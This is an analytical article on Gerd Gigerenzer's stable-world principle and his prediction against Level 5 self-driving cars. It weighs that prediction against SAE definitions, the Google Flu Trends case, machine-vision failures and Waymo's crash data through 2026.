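# Gerd Gigerenzer on self-driving cars and adapting the world to AI

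## The stable-world principle and the levels of driving automation

Gerd Gigerenzer is a German psychologist who studies how people make decisions when they lack time or information. He directs the Harding Center for Risk Literacy at the University of Potsdam and previously led a research centre at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. In 2021 and 2022 he predicted that cars able to drive anywhere without human backup would not come, and that people would instead make roads, cities and their own behaviour predictable enough for less capable machines. The prediction rests on what he calls the stable-world principle, a general claim about where complex algorithms succeed and fail. It also relies on engineers' numbered levels of driving automation to specify which kind of self-driving car is meant.

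Most of Gigerenzer's research concerns heuristics, simple rules of thumb that use a little information and ignore the rest. Gigerenzer and Brighton's *Homo Heuristicus* (2009) gives the example of a baseball player running to catch a high ball. Experiments show that players fix their eyes on the ball, start running, and adjust their speed so that the angle of gaze stays constant. This brings them to the right spot without their having to work out where it is from the wind and the ball's speed, angle and spin. Gigerenzer's more contentious finding is that, depending on the situation, a rule that ignores information can be more accurate than a method that uses all of it. Many psychologists regarded such shortcuts as a way to save effort by giving up some accuracy.

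### Risk and uncertainty

Gigerenzer explains which situations favour which method by using the distinction between risk and uncertainty that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. Under risk, as in a lottery, a person knows everything that could happen, what would follow from it, and how probable it is. Under uncertainty, the list of possibilities is incomplete or changes unexpectedly, so nobody can sensibly assign probabilities to them. In *Psychological AI*, Gigerenzer (2023) ties this to the work of the decision theorist Leonard Savage, who used the name "small world" for a situation whose possible states and consequences a person knows completely. Savage thought it "ridiculous" to apply the mathematics of expected utility, which weighs each outcome by its probability, to anything larger, even planning a picnic.

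Gigerenzer applies this distinction to AI. According to his stable-world principle, complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data, while human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty, whether data are plentiful or scarce. Chess and Go are the standard examples of stable situations. Savage classed chess as a large world because no one can work through all its possible continuations, but Gigerenzer counts it as stable because the rules never change and no unknown piece ever appears. So "stable" in his principle does not quite mean "risk" in Knight's sense. Stability depends on whether the conditions that produced the data still hold when the algorithm has to act.

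Epidemics and human behaviour are unstable. Viruses mutate, and people change what they do, sometimes in response to the forecast itself. Gigerenzer says that simple formulas with a few inputs typically predict reoffending and the outcomes of at-risk families as well as complex ones do. In *A Psychologist Explains How AI and Algorithms Are Changing Our Lives*, an interview by Lewis (2023), he said of forecasting a coronavirus, "keep your hands off complex algorithms." He also concluded that if algorithms need stability, getting the most out of AI means making the world more predictable.

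Some situations fall between stable and unstable. Economists' forecasts have beaten simple rules for steady quantities such as government spending, lost to them for volatile ones such as interest rates, and roughly matched them for economic growth. But the principle provides no way to measure stability beforehand. People can therefore reason in a circle, calling a situation unstable because an algorithm failed there and then blaming the failure on the instability. Gigerenzer offers the principle as a "first clue" to what AI can do, which seems about right.

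### The Google Flu Trends case

His favourite illustration is Google Flu Trends, a service Google launched in 2008 to estimate the spread of flu in the United States from people's Google searches. Its estimates took about a day, while official figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) arrived a week or two late. According to Behavioral Scientist's *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, an excerpt from Gigerenzer's 2022 book *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World*, the engineers went through about 50 million search terms, tried 450 million models, and kept the one that best matched the official record. That model used 45 terms, which Google kept secret.

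The model looked excellent at first. The engineers trained it on data from 2003 to 2007, and over the following year its estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's. (Estimates can correlate perfectly with outcomes and still be far off, as forecasts of 2, 3, 4 and 5 would be if the outcomes were 12, 13, 14 and 15.) Then swine flu broke out in the spring of 2009, well out of season, and Google's estimates were too low for months. The engineers then enlarged the model to about 160 terms. From August 2011 to September 2013, the enlarged model's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, in some cases by more than 50 percent. Google revised the model twice more and shut the service down in 2015.

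Gigerenzer and three co-authors then tested how well one could have predicted flu incidence with almost no model (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022, *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*). They used what they call the recency heuristic, which predicts that this week's share of doctor visits for flu will equal the share in the latest weekly report. In symbols, *p*ₜ = *o*ₜ₋₁, where *p*ₜ is the prediction for week *t* and *o*ₜ₋₁ is the CDC's figure for the week before. If flu accounted for 2.0 percent of visits last week and 2.3 percent this week, the prediction is off by 0.3 percentage points.

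They tested the rule on every week for which Google had published an estimate, from March 2007 to August 2015. The rule's average error was 0.20 percentage points, against 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. Flu made up about 1.8 percent of visits on average, so guessing zero every week would have produced an average error of about 1.8 points. As a share of the true figure, the errors were 9 percent for the rule and 20 percent for Google. In the weeks after Google's first revision, the errors were 0.19 points for the rule and 0.38 for Google, so swine flu does not explain the gap.

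The rule's lead is somewhat smaller in a comparison fairer to Google. The CDC revises its figures after first publishing them, and a forecaster at the time would have had only the first version. Using those initial figures, Katsikopoulos and colleagues found an average error of 0.27 points for the rule and 0.42 for Google's model. A regression with two adjustable numbers, given the same latest figure, slightly beat the rule, with an error of 0.24. This suggests that the rule beat Google's model mostly because it used the previous week's official report, which Google's model did not, and less because it involved no calculation.

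### Why a close fit to the past can fail

With hundreds of millions of candidate models and only 1,152 data points to match, some candidates were bound to match by accident. Google's engineers had to throw out search terms about high school basketball, which rise and fall with the winter just as flu does. A model that has absorbed coincidences of this kind describes the old data beautifully and does worse on new data. Statisticians call this overfitting, and they break a model's expected error into parts to show where it comes from:

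error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far the model's average prediction is from the truth. Variance is how much its predictions vary when it is trained on different samples, and noise is the part of the error that no model can remove. Giving a model more adjustable parameters tends to lower its bias and raise its variance. The recency heuristic has no adjustable parameters and so no variance in this sense, and it predicts better than its rival as long as its bias is not much larger. As Katsikopoulos and colleagues concede, it is hard to establish how much this contributed in the flu case because Google never disclosed the model.

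The same pattern appears outside flu prediction. Gigerenzer and Brighton report 20 prediction tasks, such as judging which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate, in which researchers compared multiple regression with two simple rules. Regression fitted the known data better but predicted new data worse. One of the simple rules decides on the first piece of evidence that separates the two options. It used 2.4 pieces on average, compared with 7.7 for regression.

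Overfitting explains only part of the failure, because even a model that does not overfit will fail when the process behind the data changes. In all the training years, flu had been high in winter and low in summer, but swine flu did not follow that pattern. Search behavior changed too, as many people who were not ill looked up flu because it was in the news. The recency heuristic has no seasonal pattern built into it, so its forecast reflects the new virus as soon as the CDC's newest report does. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also tried repeating the figure from the same week a year earlier, and the average error rose to 0.73 points, nearly twice Google's. That rule is just as simple and also uses a single data point, so the recency heuristic's accuracy depends on the data point being recent, not on simplicity alone.

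Their paper drew published commentaries. In *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2022), Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues stress the difference between testing a model on held-back data from the same population, which is standard practice in machine learning, and testing it on a population that differs from the training data. Only the second kind of test can include an event like swine flu. One commentator, Castle, supported them with a mathematical argument that after an unnoticed shift in the average, the recency heuristic has no expected bias in the next period, while the theoretically optimal model does. But Castle also cited cases in which complex models adapted to change better than simple ones. Two others, Ben Taieb and Taylor, suggested that models trained across many datasets at once might beat simple rules even in fast-changing conditions.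 Katsikopoulos and colleagues agreed that this was a good question to test, and they hold that complex and simple methods each do better in some conditions.

How far ahead a model predicts also matters. Gigerenzer reports a later flu study in which no model beat the recency heuristic at predicting one to two weeks ahead, but a neural network did best at three to four weeks.

So the flu study supports a narrower claim than the full principle. It compares formulas for forecasting a single number one step ahead. No human forecaster took part, so the half of the principle about human intelligence has to rest on other research. Gigerenzer fairly calls the case an "existence proof". He makes a broader claim in response to the objection that today's algorithms are far better than Google's were, writing that the principle applies to all algorithms that use the past to predict "an indeterminable future".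 The principle's scope then depends almost entirely on which futures are indeterminable, and a flu study cannot settle that for other fields.

### The SAE levels

The vocabulary for self-driving cars comes from SAE International, an association of more than 128,000 engineers and technical experts. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving features into six levels according to who does which part of the driving. Choosing the destination does not count as part of the driving.

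| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and reacting | Fallback when the system fails or reaches its limits | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no automation) | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 (driver assistance) | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 (partial) | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 (conditional) | System | System | A person who must stay ready | Limited |
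| 4 (high) | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 (full) | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At Level 3, a person may stop watching the road but must take over when the system alerts them. From Level 4 upwards, nobody has to take over. If something breaks, the car stops safely by itself, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder and switching on its hazard lights. Anyone in the driver's seat at these levels is a passenger and may sleep.

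Levels 4 and 5 differ in the last column, which gives the operating area and conditions, called the "operational design domain" by engineers. These include the places, road types, weather, light and speeds for which the manufacturer designed the system, and details such as whether the road has lane markings. All of the conditions must hold at once. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, by day, and at no more than 25 miles per hour. The limits usually reflect what the technology can do, though a manufacturer may also set them for commercial reasons.

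Level 4 is therefore a very broad category. Driverless airport shuttles on closed tracks have met the definition for decades, and a taxi that could drive throughout a city in mixed traffic would meet it too. SAE International rejects fractional levels such as 4.7, so the more capable taxi would get no higher rating. One can infer very little about a car from the label "Level 4" without knowing its operating area and conditions.

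A Level 5 car must be able to drive on any road in its region of the world, in all conditions that a typically skilled human driver could reasonably manage. It may stop for conditions that would also stop a person, such as a white-out snowstorm, a flooded road or glare ice, provided it pulls over safely and waits. A car that can handle every road in the United States still counts as Level 5 if the law is the only thing keeping it out of Canada.

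Gigerenzer words the levels a little differently. In Fractal's *Human decision making in the time of growing automation*, an interview, he describes Level 5 as safe driving "under the full range of driving conditions without any human backup", and Level 4 as driving without human intervention in restricted areas. The phrase about backup can mislead, since a Level 4 car within its limits doesn't need anyone ready to take over either. SAE International also allows for remote assistance, in which staff at a distance advise a driverless car when it cannot determine what to do. For example, a car might stop before an object in its lane, and an assistant looking through its cameras might indicate that the object is an empty bag and safe to drive over. The car still does the driving. If the remote person steers or brakes, SAE International calls that remote driving and does not count it as automation.

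Manufacturers assign the levels based on what they designed a system to do, and SAE International accepts that no set of tests could conclusively verify a system's level. A system designed for Level 5 would keep the label even after encountering a road it could not handle. Anyone arguing about whether Level 5 has arrived, or ever will, therefore has to consider where and when a given car can actually drive.

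## 2021 and 2022: the argument that fully autonomous cars will not come

In the title of the fourth chapter of *Klick* (2021), a popular book on keeping control in a digital world, Gigerenzer asks whether self-driving cars are within reach. His answer, which the blog Performative Bafflement quotes from the English edition, *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World* (2022), begins "There will be no self-driving cars (Level 5 automation)." He predicts instead that "our cities and roads will be redesigned" until they are stable and predictable enough for algorithms, an outcome he labels Level 4. His example is "wired highways from which human drivers are banned".

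Gigerenzer uses the everyday phrase "self-driving car" only for Level 5. A taxi with nobody in the driver's seat does not count if it cannot leave its city. Some of the disagreement over his prediction comes from this definition.

In the book and his interviews he reasons roughly as follows:

1. Complex algorithms need stable situations and plenty of data. Under uncertainty they do no better than simple rules.
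2. Traffic is uncertain, because it is full of people and people do unexpected things.
3. So no algorithm will drive safely in the full range of conditions that human drivers cope with, and Level 5 will not come.
4. Cars with limited abilities are still worth having, so people will supply the missing stability themselves, by rebuilding roads and restricting what drivers and pedestrians may do.

The third step claims more than the first supports. According to the stable-world principle, complex algorithms work *best* in stable situations, which leaves open how well they work elsewhere. A program might be worse at traffic than at chess and still drive as well as a person. Level 5 requires no more than that, and human drivers also struggle to predict one another. Performative Bafflement makes a similar criticism of the whole book, that Gigerenzer counts an algorithm's mistakes as failure without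 asking how unaided people would do. Gigerenzer can reply with the other half of his principle, that human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty. That is a reason to expect people to drive better than programs, but only crash records can show whether they do.

The argument also has a gap before its fourth step. Under SAE International's definition, a company can reach Level 4 without changing any roads, by choosing streets that suit its cars and not running them when it snows. Gigerenzer told Fractal that Level 4 was "a technology already existing", so his claim must be that it cannot spread far unless its surroundings change.

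It is hard to tell how much change Gigerenzer had in mind. *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World*, a journal review by Forbes (2024) that shares the book's title, mentions reserved lanes with fully separate walkways for pedestrians. Forbes also takes the book to mean that people will have to become easier for machines to predict, and cites the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car struck in Arizona in 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. Forbes writes that she could have been saved if the safety driver had been vigilant or if she had not been walking there. The second is the kind of adaptation Gigerenzer expects.

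Anyone can observe whether cities rebuild their roads or ban human drivers, but Gigerenzer gave no date for either. A single Level 5 car would refute his claim that none will come, but no number of years without one could prove it. Even the refutation would be contentious, because SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively verify a level. He also made the more modest claim that his principle casts doubt on "commercial fairy tales that self-driving cars are just down the road". This claim is about timing, so one can compare it with the forecasts that provoked it.

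### The forecasts he was answering

Gigerenzer's main target was Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla. He complained to Fractal that Musk announces every year that Level 5 will arrive the next year. Hochschule Osnabrück's *Mythen des autonomen Fahrens I* (2018) reports that in 2015 Musk expected fully autonomous vehicles in about two years. In 2020 Musk was "confident that we will have the basic functionality for level 5 autonomy complete" that year, a claim TechTalks disputed in *Why deep learning won't give us level 5 self-driving cars* (2020). "Basic functionality" is vague, but Tesla's Autopilot was then at Level 2, which required the driver to stay in control throughout, and no Level 5 car arrived on either schedule.

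Others in and around the industry also had doubts. Zona-M's blog post *Full self-driving cars may never happen* (2020) cites the chief executive of Volkswagen's autonomous driving division as admitting that Level 5 might never come. CleanTechnica's *True Level 5 Autonomy Isn't Possible, & Nobody Really Even Wants That* (2021) calls Level 5 unrealistic and adds that nobody really wants it. This second reason is awkward for Gigerenzer. If carmakers never build a Level 5 car because customers are content with one that covers the places they go, his prediction will come true for a reason unrelated to the stable-world principle.

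So the forecast was not unusual by 2021, but Gigerenzer's explanation for it and the redesign he expects instead set him apart. He seems to have kept to both. The notes to a later interview, El Podcast's *Why AI Still Loses to Humans*, describe the likely future as Level 4 plus changes to infrastructure, "not human-free level-5 everywhere".

### Tanks and school buses

Besides predicting what people will do, a car has to recognise what is in front of it. Gigerenzer thinks neural networks, the layered statistical models behind most machine vision, do this in a way that can produce absurd mistakes. Forbes repeats an example from the book, in which a system labelled a plane with its wing on the hard shoulder of a highway as parked at an airport. Gigerenzer calls this problem in cars the "Russian tank fallacy", which he explained in a talk for Talks at Google (2022).

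The name comes from an often-told story. In one version, the US Army trained a program to tell American tanks from Russian ones with perfect accuracy. Analysts then noticed that the weather differed between the two sets of pictures, with sunshine in all the American ones and cloud in all the Russian ones, which meant the program had learned to detect brightness.

In a more detailed version, the researchers took 200 photographs, half with camouflaged tanks and half of plain forest, and trained the network on 100 of them. It classified the other 100 without a mistake but did no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photographs. Testing on the held-back photographs had not exposed the problem because they shared the same accident of weather as the training photographs. As with flu forecasts, the remedy is to test on data from elsewhere, which Gigerenzer called "out-of-population prediction"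 in slides from 2021. A car's vision system could go wrong in the same way if its engineers trained and tested it only in sunshine.

The story of the neural network and the tanks probably never happened. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern collected dozens of tellings and found no primary source for any of them. The tellings differ on the decade, the army, whether the camera was on the ground or in orbit, and whether the network had picked up on clouds, shadows, trees or badly developed film. The story most likely began with a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles in the early 1960s about a network that found tanks in pictures. Fredkin suggested at the talk that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones, but nobody is known to have shown that he was right.

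A real project from those years fits the setting. Laveen Kanal, one of its researchers, remembered it as working well enough that the Army classified the reports. Jeff Kaufman (jefftk) points out in *Detecting Tanks* that a version printed in 1992 already called the story a "legend".

The tank story therefore illustrates a real flaw but is not evidence of it. Gwern accepts that networks learn accidental features of their data but thinks such a crude error has become less likely. Engineers now train networks on very large and varied collections of pictures, and they brighten, darken, crop and flip the pictures so that overall brightness is no longer a useful clue.

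Gigerenzer's other example is the American school bus. He told Fractal that a child who has seen one or a few can recognise the rest, whereas a deep network needs thousands of pictures and can still mistake a pattern of horizontal yellow stripes for a bus. Researchers create such images when looking for ways to fool a network, and a car is unlikely to meet one by chance. If it did, it would probably brake for a bus that was not there, which is less serious than overlooking a real one.

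Mary Cummings, an engineer, gives better evidence on that point in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021). She cites work showing that vision systems can fail to recognise familiar objects in unexpected positions, such as a motorcycle lying on the road after an accident. Other researchers made an algorithm read a stop sign as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit by putting four black and white stickers on the sign. Ordinary obstructions, such as snow over lane markings or a branch across a traffic sign, also cause problems.

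Cummings explains these failures with a distinction from cognitive science between bottom-up and top-down reasoning. Bottom-up reasoning builds a picture of the world from the senses. Top-down reasoning fills the gaps from expectation and experience, so a driver can recognise a stop sign half hidden by leaves. Cummings ranks driving tasks by how much uncertainty they involve, starting with skills such as keeping in lane, then rules such as stopping at a sign, then knowledge, and finally the expert judgement needed at, say, a junction with contradictory signs. Machine learning does well at the least uncertain tasks. On expert judgement, Cummings cites Gigerenzer's research on quick judgements from little information.

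In one of the article's cases, a driverless shuttle met a tractor-trailer that was slowly backing up. The truck's driver expected the shuttle to reverse out of the way, but it could not interpret the manoeuvre and had no ability to reverse, and the two collided. Any driver would have understood what the truck was doing, though a shuttle able to reverse would have solved part of the problem. Cummings says machine learning will not manage such negotiation "at least for the foreseeable future", which is more cautious than Gigerenzer's prediction that "there will be no" Level 5 cars. The caution seems right, because better networks might not share the perceptual failures of earlier ones. Gigerenzer can rule out Level 5 permanently only if the difficulty lies in traffic itself.

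### What "stable" means

Whether the argument holds depends on the word "stable", which Gigerenzer uses in two ways. In Behavioral Scientist's *Staying Smart in a Smart World*, an interview about the book, he describes stable situations as ones that do not change over time in an unexpected way. Moments later he calls a situation unstable "when human behavior is involved". Traffic involves human behavior, so it fails the second definition, but it could easily meet the first. Nobody can tell whether a particular driver will run the next red light, yet the share of drivers who do so at a given junction may barely change from year to year. Forbes's example of a stable world is the load on a bridge, which on a road bridge consists of traffic. Life insurers rely on the same difference between individuals and groups when they set premiums without knowing which customers will die.

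However, a steady overall pattern is not quite enough for a car, because it has to get through every encounter, whereas an insurer can tolerate being wrong about one customer. In McKinsey's *'The inflection point has arrived'*, Saswat Panigrahi of Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, described a surprise in Phoenix, where the company observed somebody driving at about 90 miles an hour in a 25-mile-an-hour zone. Panigrahi had not known people did this. Once engineers have seen such a driver, they can add similar ones to their simulations, so the important question is how many surprises are left.

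Statisticians have a way to estimate this, which goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good:

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ *n*₁ / *N*

Here *N* is the number of events observed so far and *n*₁ is the number of kinds observed exactly once. Suppose a fleet has logged a million encounters, and 50 kinds of behaviour have each appeared once. The chance that the next encounter is of an unseen kind is then about 50 in a million, or 1 in 20,000. If this figure keeps falling as the fleet drives more miles, traffic is more stable than Gigerenzer supposes. The estimate assumes that the mix of encounters stays the same. It would be too low if people changed their behaviour, for example by stepping out in front of driverless cars after learning that the cars always stop.

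Not every new kind of event is dangerous. A car needs to look only a few seconds ahead and can keep correcting itself, much as Gigerenzer's ball-catcher does. His research on heuristics gives some reason to think that a good driver, human or machine, can handle many events it cannot predict.

Without such a measure, the argument is circular, since a defender can call any city stable after driverless taxis succeed there. Gigerenzer's call for out-of-population tests suggests one possible measure. Max Planck Forschung (2024), a research magazine, reports on contests that score software on how well it predicts other road users. A high score by itself could reflect good software or orderly traffic. But if researchers trained a program in one city and compared its errors on new trips there with its errors in a second city, the difference would give a rough idea of how much conditions differed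 between the two. They would have to decide in advance how large a difference counts as instability.

### The reviewers' objections

In *Gerd Gigerenzers Buch „Klick“*, a mostly friendly review for the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, Armbruster (2021) doubts the principle's claim about humans. Gigerenzer warns that big data always come from the past and can mislead when the future differs. Armbruster agrees, but argues that judgement and intuition also grow out of experience, and that everything people know comes from a past that they or others have lived through.

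Gigerenzer can accept this and answer that people learn more from less experience. As Armbruster himself recounts, the book describes how small children form a model of the world that includes causes, effects and social norms, and AI researchers such as Yann LeCun hope that this kind of understanding explains why a learner needs only a few dozen driving lessons. But this answer places the human advantage in a kind of model that machines currently lack, and Gigerenzer told Fractal that building causal thinking, intuitive psychology and intuitive physics into AI is "the way forward". If that effort succeeded, the case against Level 5 would be much weaker. His prediction therefore also depends on the pace of AI research, which the four steps leave out.

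According to a summary by CAIS, a German centre for internet research, the communication scholar Gerhard Vowe argues in a review that Gigerenzer underestimates how quickly AI learns, for instance in processing language. Parts of the book have become outdated because AI has improved. Performative Bafflement quotes a passage that treats CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs, as hard for computers to pass, but programs now pass them.

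Gigerenzer's best reply is that progress with text need not carry over to the road, and a driverless-car company partly supports him. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, says that deploying driverless cars safely at scale takes more than better AI. Axios notes that Waymo has a commercial interest in that view, because its head start matters more if the work is long and expensive. Thirumalai's point also doesn't support the claim that fully autonomous cars will "never" come, since a company can supply the other things that deployment requires.

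Performative Bafflement is by far the rudest of the three and makes the simplest objection, that customers had already been able to book a fully autonomous car for two to three years when Gigerenzer was writing. That is a generous estimate, since Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public only in October 2020. More importantly, the rides were Level 4, which is typical of driverless taxis according to University of St. Gallen's *Robotaxi Report 2026* (2026). The blogger says Gigerenzer ruled out self-driving cars altogether, but the sentence the blog quotes specifies "Level 5". The rides show that a car can handle unpredictable people without a human driver, at least in some places, but they don't refute his claim about Level 5.

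The objection is stronger against the other half of the prediction. Gigerenzer told Fractal that Level 4 "requires a stable environment and humans that are more predictable", but Waymo's passengers were travelling on public streets among ordinary drivers. He could answer that Waymo had chosen the wide, sunny suburbs of Phoenix because they were already stable, though choosing such streets is different from rebuilding them.

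## 2020 to 2026: how driverless taxis have coped with ordinary traffic

Waymo's cars drove only about 74,000 miles without a driver in the Phoenix suburbs in 2020. The company added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and in 2024 its cars drove about 39 million driverless miles across the three cities. The mileage figures come from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. San Francisco has hills, fog, cyclists and double-parked vans, so it is a much better test of Gigerenzer's argument than a sunny suburb.

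The most damaging accident of those years happened in San Francisco and involved Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her. The car did not detect her underneath it. It was programmed to pull over after a collision, so it drove towards the curb and dragged her about 20 feet. Slotkin, a neurosurgeon who argues publicly for driverless cars, gives this account in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*. He blames Cruise for the dragging but not for the first impact.

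This accident fits Gigerenzer's argument well. Pulling over after a crash is nearly always right, but the engineers had not planned for a person lying out of the sensors' view. A human driver who had just hit someone would probably have got out to look. Cruise then omitted the dragging from its report to federal regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors later wound the company down.

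### Where driverless taxis run now

Waymo's weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025 (eWeek, *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*). In September 2026 the company opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Late in October it began adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

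Waymo does not disclose its exact fleet size. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg's city-by-city estimates, which add up to more than 3,600 cars, including over 1,200 around San Francisco and over 900 in Los Angeles. The figure of 4 million trips a month suggested in Herger's title looks high. More than half of the estimated fleet is in California, and *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports state data showing 1.53 million driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. If cars elsewhere were equally busy, the national total would be under 3 million a month.

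Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in 2025, at first with an employee supervising in the car, and has since expanded it to other parts of Texas. Amazon's Zoox serves parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. In China, Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run driverless taxis in several large cities. Among the American companies, only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage in enough detail for outsiders to work out a crash rate, so nearly everything known about the safety of robotaxis is about Waymo.

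Nobody has yet built a Level 5 car, as IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out. Bloomberg's estimates of the areas Waymo serves, including October's additions, total roughly 1,800 square miles, or about 0.05 percent of US land area. Waymo's cars now use freeways, though the company suspended freeway trips for more than two months in 2026 and resumed them at the end of July. Driving in snow remains largely untested. Denver has snowy winters, but Waymo's published crash comparison covers five cities where it hardly ever snows.

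### What the crash figures count

Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, has required companies to report crashes involving automated cars. Waymo divides its reported crashes by its driverless miles and compares the result with the rate for human drivers in the same counties, which it calculates from police reports and official estimates of miles driven. It excludes freeway driving for both Waymo and human drivers, and counts crashes regardless of fault. The company's figures up to March 2026, which Quartz (2026) and other outlets reported in July, showed 94 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over 220 million miles than would be expected at the human rate.

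Waymo has since extended the count to June 2026 and 271 million miles, and the reduction is now 95 percent. Waymo's cars had about three such crashes over that distance, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Three is a small number, but even with the usual allowance for chance, the true reduction is probably between 85 and 99 percent, if the human rate is right.

The most recent peer-reviewed study of crash rates, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, used the same method on 56.7 million miles. Its authors work for Waymo. They found 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 87 to 99, and no type of crash in which Waymo was significantly worse. Waymo's newer figures for crashes with any reported injury have the same pattern:

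| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Waymo, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

The software has some of its best results at intersections and around pedestrians, where a driver most needs to anticipate others. If it could not cope with unpredictable people, its results there would probably be among its worst. Its smallest advantage over human drivers is in rear-end crashes, where the other driver is usually the one who fails to stop. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did, while other vehicles ran into theirs only 40 percent less often.

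Caution may explain part of this. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data and so can include every American operator. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, driverless cars were standing still 65 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for human-driven cars. A car that stops when its predictions are uncertain does not have to predict other people very well. Stopping in these cases is close to the kind of simple rule Gigerenzer recommends for uncertain situations, though it holds up the traffic behind.

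### The independent check and the choice of human drivers

Teoh and colleagues provide the best evidence from outside Waymo. The federal reports include scrapes that ordinary drivers would not report to the police, so the three researchers read the description of each incident from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They kept 159 of the 736 crashes. Waymo's cars had 64 of these while driving without a human driver, over about 50 million miles, a crash rate 68 percent lower than that of human drivers in the same urban areas. Their rate of crashes with injuries was 81 percent lower. The researchers acknowledge that their judgments were subjective and warn that the results may not hold for other companies or future cities. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than the human rate, though the data there were limited.

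In San Francisco, the IIHS team found a reduction of only 35 percent for crashes of all kinds, whereas Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes there. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS figures give a reduction of about 76 percent. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from different estimates of the crash rate for human drivers. Waymo puts that rate in San Francisco at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and the IIHS puts it at 1.27. The IIHS team averaged over the whole urban area and used police reports without adjustment. Waymo gave more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most, and it added an allowance for the roughly one-third of injury crashes that people never report. Both adjustments are reasonable, but their size depends on Waymo's modelling. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on either baseline.

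About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so they had no occupants who could be injured. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42 percent of the apparent difference in how often crashes injure someone. Crashes that set off an airbag are also 82 percent less frequent for Waymo than for human drivers. Empty cars cannot account for that difference, because Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car.

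One could also object that the average human driver is too low a standard. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a car can beat it without being as good as an attentive driver. Part of the advantage might also come from newer vehicles. But in a study of insurance claims that the reinsurer Swiss Re did with Waymo, Waymo's cars led to 90 percent fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than human-driven cars from recent model years.

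### Why the comparison of deaths is still open

Deaths are too rare for a comparison at this mileage. In the United States they have run at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At a rate of 1.19, the 220 million miles in the July reports would bring

expected deaths = 1.19 × (220 million ÷ 100 million) ≈ 2.6

A fleet as dangerous as the average driver would cover that distance without a death about 7 percent of the time by chance.

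The national average is a poor comparison because it covers freeways and fast rural roads as well as city streets. The IIHS data allow a closer one. On surface streets in Waymo's cities, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 271 million miles would produce about six involvements, and Slotkin counts two. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because at the human rate there would still be about a 6 percent chance of two or fewer.

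The two fatal crashes in Slotkin's count show how little we can learn about Waymo's driving from such small numbers. In one, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and a hit-and-run driver then killed him. In the other, a person driving at about 98 miles an hour in San Francisco hit a line of cars at a red light, including an empty Waymo. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, objects that the second crash makes up a third of the statistical case in a New York report that found Waymo's cars more dangerous than the city's professional ride-hail drivers.

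### David Zipper's doubts

In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (January 2026), David Zipper, a transport writer and senior fellow at the MIT Mobility Initiative, argued that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. He added that there were better ways to make roads safer even if the technology proved less dangerous. *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, published in The Argument, replied that the evidence already pointed to a very large safety advantage for Waymo.

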